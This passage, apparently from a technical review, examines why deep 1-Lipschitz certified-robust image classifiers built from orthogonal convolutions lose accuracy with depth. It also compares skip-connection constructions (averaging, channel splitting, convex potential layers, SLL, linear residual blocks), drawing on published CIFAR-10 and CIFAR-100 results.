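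These constraints may well contribute to BCOP's decline, but the sweep does not isolate their effect. The Cayley layer avoids this difficulty because its parameters are unconstrained, yet it does no better in deep networks.

### Closeness to the identity

When the exponent $A$ is zero, an SOC layer is the identity. Xu and colleagues argue that SOC layers are biased towards the identity because SOC rescales $A$ to be small. They regard this as a weakness that limits what the layer can express. They also suggest that it makes SOC easy to train, because the exponential series begins

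$$\exp(A)\,x = x + Ax + \tfrac12 A^2x+\dots,$$

and the first two terms have the form of a skip connection.

In SOC, this bias includes a limit on how far each layer can rotate a vector. The exponential turns an eigenvalue $i\theta$ of $A$ into a rotation by the angle $\theta$. SOC rescales its filter so that the norm of $A$ never exceeds 2.1, so no layer can turn a vector by more than 2.1 radians, or about 120 degrees, whereas a general orthogonal matrix can reverse a vector. The rescaling also stops $A$ from reaching zero, so an SOC layer cannot be exactly the identity, although it can leave most channels unchanged.

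Xu's group tested the idea indirectly. Adding an explicit skip connection to a 20-layer SOC network barely changed its certified accuracy (from 61.87% to 61.76%), while their own LOT layer did benefit. They also plotted the training loss around the trained weights. The surface was rough for LOT without skip connections and smooth for SOC with or without them. These results fit the hypothesis, but SOC performs best at 20 layers, so the test does not cover the depths where its accuracy declines. A more direct test would vary the limit on $A$ and measure the effect at depths up to 40 layers. Singla and Feizi report only that their chosen scale gave faster convergence with no loss in performance.

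Two other layers make a simple version of this explanation doubtful. The Cayley formula also gives the identity when its parameters are zero, so whether a Cayley network starts near the identity depends on the size of its starting weights, which the depth comparison does not report. The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer of Lai and colleagues does not make small rotations at all. For an unconstrained matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows, it uses

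$$W = I-2V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T ,$$

which reverses every direction in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Lai's group report that deep networks of BRO layers are competitive with those built from SOC or LOT. If so, a deep orthogonal network can do without small rotations, though BRO does leave some directions untouched.

### Padding

The layers also differ in padding. BCOP and Cayley wrap the image around at its edges, while SOC surrounds it with zeros. Xu and colleagues tested both options for LOT at 20 layers and found a certified accuracy of 61.15% with wrapping and 63.54% with zeros. This 2.4-point gap is much smaller than the gap of almost 10 points between BCOP and SOC at that depth.

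Wrap-around padding might reduce accuracy more in deeper networks. In the last stage of LipConvnet, where images are 2 by 2, this padding makes a pixel's left and right neighbours the same pixel, and each increase in depth adds another convolution there. This is a guess, because the published sweeps do not vary padding and depth together.

LOT's version of zero padding also weakens norm preservation. The layer adds a border of zeros, applies an orthogonal convolution that wraps around, and then cuts off the border and any signal that has moved into it. Lai's group uses the same procedure for BRO and observed a minor drop in norm as a result. Xu's comparison therefore favours the option that preserves norms less exactly.

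### Later sweeps on the same architecture

Four modifications of the original design have depth results that can be compared. The table gives the best certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with its depth in brackets, and the accuracy at 40 layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, 40 layers | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC with MaxMin | 61.92 (20) | 54.36 | 29.39 (10) | 27.98 |
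| SOC with Householder activation | 61.92 (15) | 58.12 | 34.30 (10) | 32.79 |
| The same with certificate regularization | 62.96 (15) | 59.04 | 34.77 (20) | 32.57 |
| SOC with new pooling and classifier | 67.13 (5) | 65.51 | 39.27 (25) | 38.69 |
| LOT with averaging skip connections | 63.54 (20) | 62.69 | 32.23 (30) | 30.91 |
| The same with Householder activation and certificate regularization | 64.49 (25) | 63.50 | 35.54 (30) | 34.59 |

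On CIFAR-100, the networks with a Householder activation also have the freer last layer described earlier, whose rows need not be perpendicular. For SOC, the two changes together add 4.9 points to the original network at 10 layers and 4.8 points at 40. The last layer accounts for 3.9 of those points at 10 layers but only 1.7 at 40, and the activation accounts for the rest.

On CIFAR-10, replacing MaxMin with the learnable Householder activation of Singla and colleagues adds 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 5 layers and 3.7 points at 40. Both activations preserve gradient norms exactly, so the improvement must come from something else. Greater flexibility could explain it, although a second version with more linear pieces reached only 54.96% at 40 layers, hardly better than MaxMin. Certificate regularization, which directly rewards larger margins, helps more at larger radii. At a radius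 of 108/255, combining it with the Householder activation raises the 40-layer network's certified accuracy from 24.13% to 32.87%, though the best depth at that radius is still 20 layers.

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, used a slightly different LipConvnet with one extra convolution at the start. With their baseline of SOC, MaxMin and ordinary max pooling, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 again falls with depth, from 63.31% for LipConvnet-20 to 55.74% for LipConvnet-40. The faster gradient computation described earlier does not change this pattern.

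They then replaced the pooling layers and the final classifier. The new pooling layer reduces each pair of values to its distance from a learned curve, which is 1-Lipschitz. The new classifier is a small network with one hidden layer, which they train to withstand perturbations of its input. Because everything before the classifier is 1-Lipschitz, a radius certified at its input also holds for the image. With both changes, LipConvnet-40 improves by 9.8 points to 65.51%, and the gap between the best depth and 40 layers shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.6.

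These networks use the same convolutions and activations as the baseline. A stack of 40 plain orthogonal layers can therefore reach much higher accuracy than in the original sweep, and part of the decline must depend on how the network pools and classifies its features. But the shallowest network is still the best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 37.50% at LipConvnet-15 to 39.27% at LipConvnet-25 and then stays within about half a point of that.

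Among networks without a new classifier, LOT's certified accuracy varies least with depth. With none of the other additions, it stays between 61.76% and 63.54% on CIFAR-10 at all eight depths. But these are not plain networks. Xu and colleagues found deep LOT networks hard to train, so they averaged each intermediate layer's output with its input and initialized most of those layers as the identity. At the start of training, the extra layers therefore barely change their input, and a 40-layer network behaves much like a shallow one.

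It is hard to say which of these choices prevents the decline. Lai and colleagues found that LOT layers are not orthogonal when they start from a standard random initialization, because the iteration that computes them fails on badly conditioned parameters. Starting from the identity may help by keeping the layers orthogonal, making the network behave like a shallow one at first, or both.

### Whether the best depth moved

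On CIFAR-10, the best depth in the table ranges from 5 to 25 layers, with no steady trend towards deeper networks. Most of these differences are too small to interpret, because with 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from sampling alone is about half a point. The Householder networks, for example, score 61.92% at 15 layers and 61.76% at 20. On CIFAR-100, LOT peaks at 30 layers, but its simpler version scores only 0.06 points higher there than at 20. The modifications mainly reduced the accuracy lost by adding layers and did little to make deeper networks more accurate than shallow ones.

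Variation between training runs also adds uncertainty, especially at 40 layers. The freer last layer changes SOC's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a point or less at every depth up to 35, but raises it by 3.9 points at 40, to 58.27%. The 2022 baseline also has this last layer but reaches only 55.74%. Slightly different versions of the 40-layer SOC network therefore range from 54% to 58%. All of them are well below the 20-layer result of about 62%, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain by several points. BCOP with the freer last layer is also erratic on CIFAR-100, scoring 14.88% at 35 layers and 18.68% at 40.

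Certified accuracy at a small radius can also hold steady in deep networks while accuracy under larger attacks falls. Xu's group tested SOC networks with Householder activations and certificate regularization, using attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8/255. The Euclidean length of such a perturbation can be about twelve times the certified radius of 36/255. Accuracy under attack was between 26% and 29% for all depths up to 30 layers, but only 14.09% at 35 layers and 11.68% at 40. Between 30 and 35 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose slightly, from 60.64% to 61.30%.

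### Underfitting or overfitting

The depth tables in these papers report only test accuracy. Training accuracy would help distinguish underfitting from overfitting. If it also falls with depth, the deeper networks are underfitting, probably because of the optimization, since extra layers can stay close to the identity. If it stays high while test accuracy falls, the networks are overfitting, as the very deep tanh networks of Xiao's group did.

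An experiment with extra data gives some indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to label 500,000 unlabelled images, then added them to the 50,000 original training images. The table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, of plain SOC networks with MaxMin.

| Layers | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.18 | 59.14 |
| 10 | 60.86 | 60.15 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 62.11 |
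| 20 | 61.87 | 62.51 |
| 25 | 60.17 | 62.03 |
| 30 | 59.06 | 61.06 |

With eleven times as many images, the best depth is still 20 layers, although the drop from 20 to 30 layers shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.5. Deeper networks should have pulled ahead if overfitting were the main cause, so this points towards underfitting, though overfitting may contribute. The evidence is weak because the new labels contain many errors. Adding the images lowered clean accuracy at 20 layers from 76.90% to 72.77%.

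### Limits of the design

LipConvnet gets deeper by adding the same number of layers to every stage, without changing any stage's width. Each step of five layers adds about 3.1 million weights, three-quarters of them in a convolution on 2-by-2 images, which have little spatial structure left to learn from. A design that put its extra layers into the earlier stages might have a different best depth.

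The datasets are also small. On Tiny-ImageNet, Xu's group tested only 5 to 20 layers. SOC's certified accuracy rose from 19.74% at 5 layers to 21.21% at 10 and then stayed flat. Long training times make longer or repeated sweeps difficult. At the speeds Singla and Feizi measured, training a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 takes about 8 hours with SOC and 16 with BCOP. The tables give one result per setting, with no spread across runs.

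The shared learning rate may matter most. All the LipConvnet sweeps start at 0.1 whatever the depth, which may suit shallow networks better than deep ones and so account for some of the measured decline. In the deep linear networks that Saxe's and Hu's groups analysed, the learning rate had to shrink in proportion to 1/depth. A similar effect is plausible here, because if each layer turns its input by a small angle in one update, the combined change can be eight times as large with 40 layers as with 5.

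## Residual blocks with a controlled Lipschitz constant: constructions and gradient behaviour

Plain orthogonal networks lose accuracy beyond about 20 layers, so several groups have tried to build skip connections into certified networks. The difficulty is adding a block's input to its output without ruining the certificate.

### Why the usual bound is too large

A residual block computes $r(x)=x+g(x)$, where the branch $g$ is a small network. Lipschitz bounds add, so if $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, the block has the bound $1+K$. With $K=0.5$, the bound is 1.5 for one block and $1.5^{12}$, about 130, for twelve. A margin that certifies a radius of 0.2 in a 1-Lipschitz network would certify a radius of only 0.0015 in this twelve-block network.

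The bound is exact only if the branch's output changes in the same direction as its input. Suppose $g$ rotates a plane by 90 degrees and halves the result. The change in the branch's output is then perpendicular to the change in its input, so by Pythagoras the block stretches every distance by $\sqrt{1+0.25}$, about 1.118. Twelve such blocks have a Lipschitz constant of $1.118^{12}$, about 3.8, so the bound of 130 is about 34 times too large.

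Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that the bound is usually loose because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. (A different Hu wrote the convergence proof for linear networks.) Their argument is a heuristic, since a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, not a random one. For example, the bound is exact for $g(x)=x/2$.

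Dividing the block by $1+K$ makes it 1-Lipschitz, but if $1+K$ overestimates the block's Lipschitz constant, the division shrinks every gradient. In the rotation example, the rescaled block multiplies the norm of every gradient by $1.118/1.5$, or about 0.745, so twelve blocks leave about 3% of the original norm.

### Averaging two branches

Su, Byeon and Huang (2021), in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, replace the sum with a weighted average,

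$$f(x)=\alpha f_1(x)+(1-\alpha)f_2(x),$$

where training chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If both branches are 1-Lipschitz, the average is too. In the simplest case $f_2$ is the identity.

Suppose both branches have orthogonal Jacobians, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two gradients they pass back. The average then multiplies the squared norm of the gradient by

$$1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\varphi).$$

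A residual block that averages two branches preserves the gradient norm when both branches pass back the same gradient. With equal weights, averaging the identity with a 90-degree rotation keeps 0.707 of the norm, and twelve such blocks keep 1/64. If one branch is the identity and the other reverses the gradient, the two cancel completely. MaxMin reverses the difference between two units whenever it swaps them, so averaging its output with its input removes that difference. For example, the average of (3, 5) and its sorted version (5, 3) is (4, 4).

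Little gradient norm is lost when the branch changes the gradient only slightly. At an angle of 10 degrees per block, 40 equally weighted blocks still keep 86% of the norm. But averaging the branch with the identity preserves every gradient only if the branch's Jacobian is the identity at almost every input, in which case the branch can only add a constant. Setting $\alpha=1$ avoids the loss but removes the skip connection.

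Initialization matters for the same reason. Su and colleagues compared several initializations and found that the identity worked best in networks of more than 10 layers, while the choice made little difference in shallow ones. The averaging LOT networks from Xu's group also mostly start from the identity.

### Splitting the channels

The second construction of Su and colleagues avoids addition. It splits the channels into two groups $x_1$ and $x_2$, sends each through its own branch, joins the results and shuffles the channels with a permutation $P$:

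$$g(x)=P\,[\,g_1(x_1);\ g_2(x_2)\,].$$

Squared distances in the two channel groups add, so the block is 1-Lipschitz if both branches are. If $g_2$ is the identity, half the channels pass through unchanged apart from the permutation. The block's Jacobian is a block-diagonal matrix of the two branch Jacobians, multiplied by the permutation matrix. If both branch Jacobians are orthogonal, so is the block's, and the block preserves gradient norms exactly.

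This is a weaker kind of skip connection, however. The two groups cannot exchange information within a block, so the network relies on the shuffling to mix them over several blocks. The shuffling also breaks up the direct path through the network. If it were random, a channel would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of bypassing ten blocks in a row. The block is equivalent to a plain norm-preserving layer that transforms only half the channels. Su and colleagues found that splitting worked better than no skip connection but clearly worse than averaging, even though averaging loses gradient and splitting does not.

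### Descending a convex potential

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, obtain a 1-Lipschitz sum without averaging. They treat a residual network as an approximate solution of the differential equation $dx/dt=F(x)$, with depth in the role of time. Each block $x+F(x)$ is one step of Euler's method, which follows the current direction of motion for a short time. The distance between two solutions $x$ and $z$ changes at the rate

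$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x-z\|_2^2=2\,\langle x-z,\;F(x)-F(z)\rangle .$$

If $F=-\nabla f$ for a convex function $f$, called the potential, the right-hand side is never positive, so the distance between two trajectories never increases.

A linear $F(x)=Ax$ also works in continuous time if $A^\top=-A$, because $\langle v,Av\rangle=0$ for every $v$ and the distance between two solutions stays constant. However, the residual step $x+Ax$, which is an Euler step, stretches distances by a factor of 1.118 when $A$ is a 90-degree rotation scaled by one half. Meunier and colleagues show that replacing the Euler step with the midpoint rule gives the Cayley layer, and replacing it with the exact solution gives the matrix exponential used in SOC. Both are standard orthogonal layers. In the example, they give rotations of 28.1 and 28.6 degrees over one unit of time, with no change in length.

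For the convex part, an Euler step is safe if it is short enough. Let $u$ be the difference between two inputs and $v$ the difference between the gradients of $f$ there. If $\nabla f$ has Lipschitz constant $\beta$, convexity implies $\langle u,v\rangle\ge\|v\|_2^2/\beta$. A step of size $h$ then gives

$$\|u-hv\|_2^2=\|u\|_2^2-2h\langle u,v\rangle+h^2\|v\|_2^2\le\|u\|_2^2-h\left(\tfrac{2}{\beta}-h\right)\|v\|_2^2 ,$$

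so distances cannot grow as long as $h\le2/\beta$.

To turn this into a layer, take the potential $f(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i\max(w_i^Tx+b_i,0)^2$, with one term for each hidden unit. Its gradient is $W^T\sigma(Wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU and the rows of $W$ are the vectors $w_i$. The gradient's Lipschitz constant is at most $\|W\|_2^2$, the squared largest singular value of $W$. The longest step this guarantees to be safe gives the convex potential layer (CPL):

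$$z=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^T\sigma(Wx+b).$$

The branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the usual bound for the sum is 3. Because the branch is subtracted and uses the same $W$ on both sides of the activation, the block's Lipschitz constant is in fact at most 1.

### When a convex potential layer preserves gradients

The Jacobian of the layer is

$$J=I-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^TDW ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. With a single input, $W=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $x-2\max(x,0)=-|x|$. Its slope is 1 below zero and −1 above, so it preserves gradients exactly. The linearity theorem of Anil's group, which rules this out for norm-constrained ReLU networks, does not cover skip connections.

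With two inputs and $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$, the largest singular value is 1, so the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(-1,\,0.5)$ when both units are active. The layer then reverses the first component of the gradient and halves the second. In general, when all units are active, the layer multiplies the gradient component along a singular direction by $1-2s^2$, where $s$ is that direction's singular value divided by the largest one. The table compares this with spectral normalization, which has no skip connection.

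| Singular value relative to the largest | Factor under spectral normalization | Factor in a convex potential layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.62 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) calls the convex potential layer (CPL) the "residual version" of spectral normalization and says it handles vanishing gradients better. The table supports this for singular values below half the largest, where the skip connection carries the gradient past a weak branch. For singular values between half the largest and the largest, CPL loses more of the gradient than spectral normalization does, and at $1/\sqrt2$ of the largest it removes the gradient's component in that direction. Another advantage of CPL is that the skip connection carries the gradient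 past inactive units.

If the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, the layer preserves the norm of every gradient, because its Jacobian reverses the directions of the active rows and leaves directions orthogonal to them unchanged. The residual layer that Massucco's group initialized with an orthogonal Jacobian is of this type. Meunier and colleagues note that with a single row and no bias, the layer is the Householder activation, which includes MaxMin as a special case. MaxMin is therefore a residual block built from ReLU. It uses the row $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, so the unit is active when the second value is larger, and the layer then swaps the two values.

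Training does not enforce orthonormal rows, and Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that their layers only bound the norm, so the certificates may understate the network's robustness. They also show that stacking any number of these linear steps cannot produce every 1-Lipschitz linear map. With these layers, networks of up to 1,000 layers learned CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, though the greatest depths did not improve accuracy.

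The certificate also depends on an accurate estimate of $\|W\|_2$. Meunier and colleagues use the power method, which repeatedly applies $W$ and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. They run one iteration per training step, since the weights change slowly, and 100 before certifying. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the step too long. An estimate 1% too low would let a layer stretch distances by 4%, and 20 such layers could stretch them by a factor of 2.2.

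### A separate step size for each unit

CPL uses one step size for all hidden units, so the unit with the largest weights can limit all the others to a short step. Araujo and colleagues give each unit its own step size. They build on LipSDP, which Luo and colleagues describe as bounding a network's Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program (an optimization problem over matrices). Solving these programs numerically is too slow for large networks, so Araujo and colleagues looked for solutions they could write as formulas.

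In the notation used above, their layer is

$$z=x-2\,W^TT^{-1}\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $T$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if $T-WW^T$ has no negative eigenvalue. To see why, let $u$ be the change in the input and $d$ the resulting change in $\sigma(Wx+b)$. ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so $d_i(Wu)_i\ge d_i^2$ for every unit. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}\|u-2W^TT^{-1}d\|_2^2&=\|u\|_2^2-4\,d^TT^{-1}Wu+4\,d^TT^{-1}WW^TT^{-1}d\\&\le\|u\|_2^2-4\,d^TT^{-1}d+4\,d^TT^{-1}d=\|u\|_2^2 .\end{aligned}$$

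The same argument applies when $\sigma$ is tanh or the sigmoid function, but not when it is MaxMin, because MaxMin does not act on each unit separately.

Choosing $T=\|W\|_2^2\,I$ gives CPL. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) of Araujo and colleagues uses

$$T_{ii}=\sum_j\left|(WW^T)_{ij}\right|\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

with positive numbers $q_i$ that the network learns. The sum makes each diagonal entry large enough to outweigh the rest of its row, which guarantees the condition on $T$ and removes the need for the power method.

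For $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$ this gives $T=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.25)$. The second factor becomes $1-2\times0.25/0.25=-1$, so the layer no longer halves the component along that direction. Overlap between units still shrinks the gradient. If two weight vectors of length 1 are 45 degrees apart and $q_1=q_2$, each unit has $T_{ii}=1.71$. When only one of them is active, it multiplies the gradient along its weight vector by −0.17. Changing the ratio of $q_1$ to $q_2$ lengthens one unit's step but shortens the other's.

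### Deeper branches and expansive steps

CPL and SLL both have a single hidden layer in the branch, while an ordinary residual block usually has two or three convolutions. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, tried to extend the approach to branches of any depth. They bounded the eigenvalues of a much larger matrix with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which estimates eigenvalues from row sums. The resulting constraints were valid but so tight that they disabled the branch. The network could not fit $\tfrac12\sin x$, which easily meets the Lipschitz bound, and its output was close to a straight line whatever the optimizer, activation or size.

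Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, relax the constraint differently, by letting one step expand distances and making the next contract them enough to compensate. For orthogonal weights and the activation $\max(x,x/2)$, they bound the Lipschitz constant of the expansive step by $1+h_2$ and that of the contractive step by $\sqrt{1-h_1+h_1^2}$, and require the product of the two bounds to be at most 1. The contractive bound is smallest at $h_1=0.5$, where it is about 0.866, so $h_2$ can be at most about 0.155. Splitting each step into two shorter ones doubles this limit.

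This bound is also loose, because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. At $h_1=0.5$ the contractive step multiplies each component of the gradient, in suitable coordinates, by either 0.5 or 0.75, so its actual Lipschitz constant is 0.75. Even with the largest expansion the rule allows, a pair of steps passes back at most 87% of the gradient's norm, and twelve pairs at most 18%. At these step sizes, the expansive steps give the network more freedom but do not make up for the gradient norm lost in the contractive steps.

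### The linear residual block

Hu and colleagues take the activation out of the branch. Their block is

$$r(x)=x+\mathrm{Conv}(x),$$

followed by an activation such as MaxMin. Adding the input to a convolution of it gives another convolution, whose kernel is $W+\Delta$. Here $W$ is the learned kernel, and $\Delta$ has a 1 at its centre from each channel to itself and zeros everywhere else. In one dimension with one channel, the learned kernel (0.1, −0.3, 0.2) gives the combined kernel (0.1, 0.7, 0.2).

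The power method can therefore estimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole block directly. For the half-size rotation it would return 1.118 instead of 1.5, and the product over twelve blocks would be 3.8 instead of 130. This product is generally only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the twelve blocks combined.

Nothing in this block fixes the constant at 1. Hu and colleagues train with GloRo, a method from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that builds the certificate into the loss. For a predicted class $j$ and a competitor $i$, they bound how fast the gap between the two logits can change by

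$$K_{ji}=\|w_j-w_i\|_2\,K_{\text{prev}},$$

where $w_j$ and $w_i$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes and $K_{\text{prev}}$ is the product of all earlier constants. GloRo then adds an artificial class whose logit is the largest value of $f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ji}$ over the competitors. If the predicted class still scores at least as high, no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ can alter the prediction. During training, the network can beat the artificial class by increasing the margin or by reducing the constants.

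The block's Jacobian is $I+C$, where $C$ is the matrix of the convolution, so its singular values lie between $1-\|C\|_2$ and $1+\|C\|_2$, and the block can lengthen or shorten a gradient. The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, so stretching every direction equally doesn't change it. In the rotation example, twelve blocks multiply every gradient by 3.8, and the margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow by that factor. Uneven stretching reduces the radius. For example, if a block stretches some direction by a factor of 1.5 but doesn't stretch the direction that separates the classes, the certified radius falls by a third.

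### Why it can train differently from a convolution

The skip connection in this block bypasses the convolution but not the activation. After training, one could merge each kernel with its $\Delta$ to get a plain network with the same outputs and the same Lipschitz bound. Both forms can represent the same functions, because any kernel $V$ equals $(V-\Delta)+\Delta$. Even so, Hu and colleagues report that plain convolutional networks with 18 blocks failed to converge under training that worked for linear residual blocks.

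They attribute the difference to better gradient propagation and a regularizing effect. Since $\Delta$ is constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to $W$ is the same as the derivative with respect to $W+\Delta$. An optimizer that uses only gradients, including one with momentum, would therefore take identical steps in both forms if they started from the same combined kernel. So these effects can only come from the starting point or from a rule that acts on the weights themselves.

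With small random weights, the residual form starts close to the identity, whereas a plain convolution starts as a random mixture of its inputs. If $\|C\|_2$ is 0.1 in each of 18 blocks, their convolutions together keep at least 15% of the length of any gradient, and usually far more. In a wide linear network of 18 Gaussian layers, the smallest singular value is zero. Weight decay increases the difference during training, because it moves a residual block towards the identity but a plain convolution towards the zero map.

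A plain convolution would therefore train the same way if its kernel started at $\Delta$ plus small random weights and decayed towards $\Delta$. Qi et al. used a related initialization, starting every convolution as the identity. Hu et al. point out that earlier designs such as DiracNet and RepVGG also reparameterized convolutions this way. Those designs were meant to make optimization easier, while the linear residual block was first introduced to get a tight Lipschitz bound.

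### Closeness to the identity

Most of these designs give up exact gradient norm preservation but gain a path close to the identity. That path can preserve the gradient's direction approximately, which orthogonality alone does not. Suppose each block's Jacobian differs from the identity by at most 0.01 in norm. After 40 blocks, the gradient has changed by at most $1.01^{40}-1$, or 49%, of its original length, so it has turned by less than 30 degrees. A single random orthogonal layer of the same width preserves the length exactly but typically turns the gradient by about 90 degrees. Early and late layers of a near-identity network therefore receive similar training signals, which may make their updates easier to coordinate. This is a plausible explanation for the benefit of skip connections, but none of the derivations above proves it.

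A layer can also have both properties, as an SOC layer with a small exponent does. *LipNeXt*, the 1-Lipschitz design reported to gain from depth, comes close to this without a skip connection. Its block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel, rotates them back and applies a second orthogonal matrix. It then takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. Apart from the sign, the absolute value is the scalar convex potential layer. Every step of the block preserves the gradient's norm. When the second matrix is the identity, the linear part of the block leaves three-quarters of the channel directions unchanged.

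## Controlled comparisons of networks with and without skip connections

The constructions above keep a Lipschitz bound, but this does not show whether skip connections make a deep certified network more accurate. The direct test is to train the same network with and without them, changing nothing else. Several groups have run similar tests, but some used orthogonal convolutions and measured only accuracy under attack, while others measured certified accuracy in networks that are not orthogonal.

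### Removing the skip connections from a 22-layer orthogonal network

Su and colleagues made the convolutions of a 22-layer wide residual network orthogonal using their SC-Fac (separable complete factorization) layer, which combines a horizontal and a vertical one-dimensional orthogonal convolution. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with averaging skip connections, with channel splitting, and with no skip connections, keeping the rest of the architecture the same. The table shows accuracy in percent, with PGD attacks at radius 36/255.

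| Skip connection | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.59 | 59.22 |
| Channel splitting | 75.21 | 66.00 |
| Averaging | 87.82 | 76.46 |

Gradient norms cannot explain this ranking, because averaging is the only one of the three that reduces them. Su and colleagues initialized their convolutions as permutations. With that initialization, if the two branches of each block start with equal weight, the nine blocks of a typical 22-layer wide residual network would together keep only about 4% of a typical gradient's norm. The network with averaging still scored 17 points higher than the plain one under attack.

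None of these figures is certified. The networks first normalize each image by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of each colour channel is about a quarter of the pixel range, so dividing by it multiplies distances by about four. Su and colleagues certified only one network, a smaller plain one without normalization, which reached 58.68% at 36/255.

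The plain 22-layer network is also a weak baseline. A plain 20-layer SOC network has a certified accuracy of 61.92%, so its accuracy under PGD at that radius is at least as high, compared with 59.22% for the 22-layer network. One possible reason is that Su and colleagues chose the kernel size and pooling in tests on 10-layer residual networks, where accuracy under attack ranged from 68.81% to 74.29% depending on such choices, and then used the same settings for the plain network. The 17-point gap therefore probably overstates the benefit of skip connections.

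These figures come from the 2021 version of the paper. The version published in 2022, *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks by a Paraunitary Framework*, still reports that deep orthogonal networks with either kind of skip connection substantially outperform shallower ones.

The 2021 version also varies depth in networks with averaging skip connections. For comparison, it includes a layer that makes only the reshaped kernel orthogonal, which bounds the norm without preserving it. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks for three width factors, which multiply the number of channels.

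| Layers | SC-Fac, width 1 | SC-Fac, width 3 | SC-Fac, width 6 | Reshaped kernel, width 1 | Reshaped kernel, width 3 | Reshaped kernel, width 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.92 | 69.70 | 72.18 | 70.55 | 74.44 | 76.41 |
| 22 | 67.95 | 70.88 | 74.30 | 72.40 | 74.36 | 75.66 |
| 34 | 69.21 | 71.85 | 75.09 | 71.38 | 73.84 | 75.03 |

The exactly orthogonal networks gain two to three points of accuracy at every width when depth increases from 10 to 34 layers. The reshaped-kernel networks gain less than a point at the smallest width and lose accuracy at the other two. Exact norm preservation may therefore help networks with skip connections benefit from extra depth. But it is not necessary for high accuracy, since the reshaped-kernel networks score higher in eight of the nine comparisons.

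The earlier claim that identity initialization works best beyond 10 layers comes from the main text of Su and colleagues' paper, but the results in their appendix do not support it. In the 22-layer network, accuracy under attack was 76.46% with permutations, 75.49% with the identity, and 75.71% and 75.43% with two other schemes. The identity was ahead only in the 10-layer network, by 0.3 points. The appendix therefore recommends permutations. All four schemes are within about a point of each other, so starting at the identity cannot account for the large benefit of averaging.

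### Plain, ordinary residual and linear residual networks

Hu and colleagues compared certified accuracy for three kinds of block in the same overall design. A first convolution reduces the image to 16 by 16 positions, a stack of blocks with 256 channels processes it, and a few final layers classify the result. MaxMin follows every block. A plain block is a single convolution, and a linear residual block adds its input to the output of a single convolution. An ordinary residual block has two convolutions in its branch, with MaxMin between them. All the networks use GloRo training with EMMA (efficient margin maximization), a loss that increases the margin over every competing class at once instead of only the closest one.

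Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

| Dataset | Type of block | 6 blocks | 12 blocks | 18 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 77.9 / 64.0 | 72.5 / 59.2 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary residual | 74.2 / 60.3 | 74.0 / 60.0 | 73.9 / 60.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear residual | 79.9 / 65.5 | 80.4 / 66.3 | 81.0 / 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 51.8 / 36.5 | 50.6 / 35.0 | did not converge |
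| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary residual | 48.4 / 33.5 | 48.1 / 33.5 | 48.2 / 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear residual | 53.6 / 37.2 | 54.2 / 37.8 | 54.3 / 38.0 |

Ordinary skip connections stop the decline with depth, but at 6 blocks they lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points compared with the plain network. Only the linear residual networks improve as they get deeper. The difference between the two residual designs is not due to the number of layers, because a network with 6 ordinary blocks scores 60.3% and one with 12 linear blocks scores 66.3%, though both have the same number of convolutions in their blocks.

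Hu and colleagues attribute the lower certified accuracy of ordinary residual networks to the loose Lipschitz bound of their blocks. In every network that converged on CIFAR-10, between 81% and 83% of the correctly classified images also received a certificate. The ordinary residual networks therefore have lower certified accuracy because they classify fewer images correctly, not because the certificate rejects a larger share of their correct answers. Their clean accuracy is probably lower because training against an overestimated Lipschitz constant restrains the network more than necessary.

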